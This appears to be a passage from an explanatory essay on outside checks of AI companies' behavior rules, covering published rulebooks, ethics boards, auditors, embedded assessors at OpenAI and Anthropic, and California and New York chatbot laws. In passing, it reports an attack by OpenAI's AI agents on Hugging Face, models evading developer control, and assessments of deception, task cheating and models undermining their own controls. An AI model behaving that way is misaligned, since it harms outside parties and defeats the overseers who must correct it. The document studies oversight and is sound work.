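An outsider who knows little about the product and misses twice as much as a colleague does would still help more than the colleague. The last row describes someone who has absorbed some of the company's assumptions, perhaps from friends who work there. OpenAI similarly describes its own external testing as a protection against self-confirmation.

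Some outsiders can also impose consequences that the company can't waive. The library's director can overrule the children's librarian but can't overrule a judge. However, independent outsiders often lack this power. A researcher who criticizes a public rulebook can't make the company change it, and a court usually hears about a rule only after it has hurt someone.

Much of the outside oversight set up in 2025 and 2026 was meant for catastrophic risks, such as models that help build weapons or escape their developers' control, so it may never cover rules about what a chatbot can say to a child.

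### Publishing the rules

The easiest way for a company to get outside readers for its rulebook is to publish it. Because OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, Xie and colleagues could search it for contradictions, and the Raine family's lawyers could compare its versions, without asking permission. Meta had not published its standards, so critics could examine them only after they leaked.

Critics can find a harmful rule only if the company publishes it. If the library posted its principles but kept its examples private, the public would learn that it wants to help readers enjoy books, but not that it sends fasting guides to a thirteen-year-old. OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more than that, but both keep their most detailed guidance private, which is where a ruling on such a specific request would probably appear.

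Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons apply to certain behavior rules. A guideline that stated exactly how much the model may reveal about a software flaw would show attackers how to word their requests. Worked examples by experts are expensive to write, and a competitor could train its own model on them.

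These reasons are much weaker in the example of the lonely boy. Learning that a chatbot is allowed to tell a child it will miss him doesn't make anyone more dangerous, and a competitor gains little from one sentence. A company could publish its rules on children and emotional attachment, withhold those on cyberattacks, and list the subjects it had left out.

Publication may also change what people write. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee voiced less disagreement with the chairman after 1993, when they learned that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings. Drafters who expect journalists and plaintiffs to read a rulebook might replace a clear example with "respond with appropriate warmth" and move the example to the contractors' guide. No one seems to have measured this for behavior rules. A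 duty to publish every text that graders use would be harder to evade than a duty to publish "the rules," but it would expose more material that attackers could exploit.

### Boards and auditors

A company can instead let a small group of outsiders read the private material. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, identify five choices that determine how far such a board can reduce risk. Applied to the library, they raise these questions:

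| Design choice | Questions for the library |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Does the board review worked examples, or only new products? |
| Legal structure | Is it a committee that the director can dissolve, or a separate organization? |
| Membership | Does anyone on it work with children, and who picks the members? |
| Decisions | How does it decide, and must the library obey? |
| Resources | Can it pay someone to read 500 examples and the contractors' guide? |

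This set of options is not a tested design, and Schuett and colleagues note that several earlier boards failed. Companies have adopted parts of it. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, but only about users' posts. OpenAI's wellbeing council advises on how a chatbot should treat people, but its advice is not binding.

Jonas Schuett proposed internal auditors as a different check in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). These auditors work for the company but report to its board of directors instead of its senior managers. They assess whether the company's risk controls work, and Schuett suggested they could also receive reports from whistleblowers.

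An auditor at the library could draw thirty approved examples at random, ask each approver which ones they had read, and check whether the contractors' guide contains anything that nobody approved. She wouldn't decide whether the chatbot may say it will miss a boy. Her checks would detect examples that went unread or bypassed review. They would do less about a harm that all the approvers had seen and accepted, since the approvers would have followed the procedure correctly.

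*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares in-house teams, outside providers and combinations of the two. In co-sourcing, one such combination, the internal team plans the audits and follows up on the results, and outside specialists join particular audits. The specialists bring skills the team lacks, while the team knows where the company keeps its documents. The specialists also make the audit look more independent, though it may not be. Schuett mentions a concern from research on external audits that an organization's legitimacy can depend more on being seen to be audited than on the substance of the audit.

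No leading AI company appears to have announced an internal audit of how it approves behavior rules. However, the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation has a Safety and Security Committee, which is due to receive the unredacted findings of at least one of the outside teams that OpenAI began admitting in late 2026.

### Assessors with desks at the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI that month, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on October 15. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

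| Assessor | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in its largest run of reinforcement learning, and the systems that monitor its models |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
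| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training |

None of these descriptions includes a review of what the behavior rules permit. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use." That is a reasonable priority after an attack by the company's own agents, but it wouldn't lead an assessor to examine a rule on romance or fasting.

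Transluce probably comes closest to providing an outside check on such rules. Its staff will examine OpenAI's tests for manipulation, and telling a lonely child that a program will miss him is arguably manipulative. But a test based on the rulebook can't reveal faults in the rulebook, so Transluce would have to question the rulebook as well as the test. Transluce studies child safety in its other work, but its announcement doesn't list child safety as a subject of the pilot.

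Anthropic's arrangement is broad enough that METR might examine how the company approves rules, but METR's published assessments have covered other subjects. Meta also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk that AI agents inside the participating companies would act against their developers' wishes, not what Meta's chatbots are allowed to say to users.

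### Access on the company's terms

An assessor who wanted to know how the library's fasting example got approved would need to read the drafts, talk to the approvers and publish what she learned. The current agreements restrict all three.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI approves the Transluce employees who take part and decides on each request for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce otherwise controls its report and may disclose which requests OpenAI declined. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's.

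Apollo Research has placed a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. The team can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If an approver told Apollo that nobody had read page 140, OpenAI could decline to confirm this, and Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

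Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be especially useful for investigating a rule because they may show an approver's doubts that the sign-off sheet leaves out. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

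Anthropic grants more access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that quotes the company's terms. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and communications with lawyers. METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified.

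This is a real change from the previous terms, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions.

Under the new arrangement, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and list the subjects of the important redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A company would find it harder to withhold a harmful rule about children on the grounds that it could help competitors. It might still be able to withhold the approvers' comments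 on the rule by claiming legal privilege if one of the approvers was a lawyer.

### Who picks and pays the outsiders

Auditors who need a company's cooperation are not fully outsiders. *AI auditing* (2024) classifies anyone with a contractual relationship to the company as an internal auditor, a definition that includes METR, Apollo and Transluce. External auditors have no such contract, so they struggle to get information, and companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods. Unless a law gives reviewers both access to the rulebook and protection from dismissal by the company, the public has to choose between the two.

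In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too many ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Such ties may leave even an honest reviewer with some of the staff's blind spots, like the outsider in the last row of the table.

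Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it may not welcome findings that discourage deployment. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

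The company also controls the timing of publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's principles is to have time to fix a finding before it is published. That protects users when the finding is a security flaw that others could exploit. If the finding is a harmful rule, the company could remove the passage before anyone read about it, as Meta did after reporters asked questions. Children would be better off, but parents whose children had already used the chatbot would learn about the danger late.

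### Laws on catastrophic risk

A law can require steps that would otherwise be voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition would not cover a rule that harmed thousands of children in separate conversations.

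New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, beginning in 2028. If the auditors confine themselves to catastrophic risk, they will have no reason to read a company's detailed rules for how its AI should behave.

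SB 53 also penalizes developers who break their own published frameworks. This makes the frameworks enforceable, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

### Laws on what chatbots may do

Other laws deal directly with chatbots and children. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The library's novel-recommending chatbot might not have met that definition until the drafters had it tell users it missed them.

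SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct.

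That last duty is narrow, because a chatbot could hold a "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child, or praise an eight-year-old's body, without producing either kind of output. The law's specific ban therefore might not have covered Meta's worst passages. The duty also depends on what the operator knows. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that this may depend on what information the operator collects, and that detecting suicidal thoughts may require it to analyze and keep sensitive conversations. That would concern the library's lawyer, who was glad that nobody reads children's chats.

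An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to undergo regular independent audits and report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to a California Legislature analysis. The enacted law requires neither. From July 2027, operators must instead report their protocols and how often they referred users to crisis services. Referral counts show how often a safeguard operated, but reveal little about what the chatbot said before or afterward.

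People injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation and for a court order. A family could use such an order to force a change that a company's approvers had refused to make, if the rule broke one of the law's specific duties.

In September 2026, California returned to audits with a law that requires chatbot developers to publish annual assessments of risks to children and submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that the same set of bills limits chatbot sessions. An auditor who tested the library's chatbot while posing as a lonely child would see the harmful answer even without access to the rulebook.

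New York's law, signed on October 28, 2026, prohibits companies from offering users under 18 chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit conversations.

| Law | Meta's rule on romance with children | The library's "I'll miss you terribly" |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Not specifically banned unless it leads to explicit images or direct encouragement | Allowed, with reminders that the chatbot is not human |
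| California's law of September 2026 | A risk assessment or audit could expose it | A risk assessment or audit could expose it |
| New York's law of October 2026 | Banned if explicit, and perhaps if it builds dependency | Perhaps banned, if it builds dependency |
| Laws on catastrophic risk | Not covered | Not covered |

The ban on emotional dependency would have changed the library's review. The lawyer, who found no problem with the boy's example under the old law, would now have to ask whether the answer could make him dependent. She might still decide that one friendly sentence can't do that, and courts have not yet defined "emotional dependency".

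The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $25,000. How much that deters a large company depends on what counts as a violation. A single penalty would be trivial, but if each of 10,000 conversations counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $250 million. New York is also creating a complaints website, so parents will not have to rely on the company's feedback form to report a bad answer. Both states' laws are too recent to have shown results by early December 2026.

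None of these child-safety duties, as described, requires a company to disclose who approved a rule. But in September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain, among other things, how they develop and approve chatbot characters and how they test for harm to children. The FTC can demand such answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A similar study of social media and video services began in December 2020 and led to a public report in September 2024, so the public may wait years to learn what the companies wrote.

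### Exposing a rule after approval

An employee who knows about a harmful rule can act sooner than a regulator. SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover staff whose job is to assess critical safety incidents, and mainly when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law. They apply to reports made to authorities and to certain people inside the company, not to journalists. The law would probably not protect an employee who gave reporters a rule on romance with children.

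The child-safety laws may help indirectly by making harmful rules easier for employees to report. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell the authorities about a suspected violation of any law. That protection is hard to use when a rule is merely distasteful, but employees can rely on it once a statute bans the behavior the rule permits.

Some company policies go further than SB 53. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* invites reports about possible breaches of law or company policy and about serious risks to the health or safety of customers or society, and it prohibits retaliation. The inclusion of serious risks matters most here because a harmful behavior rule is itself company policy, so following it doesn't breach policy. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, called OpenAI's the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies in *OpenAI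 Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

Employees also judge a policy by what happens to their colleagues. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies a week after it fired them from their safety jobs. They said the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts as they used to, and they denied being the source of a leak to the press. The letter gives only their side, but if they are right about the fear, it also weakens the embedded assessors, who depend on employees to tell them where to look.

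Courts can order a company to report on itself. The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to do this, with no outside monitor. If a report left out a rule that still allowed romance with teenagers, the employees who work with the rulebook would be the most likely to notice.
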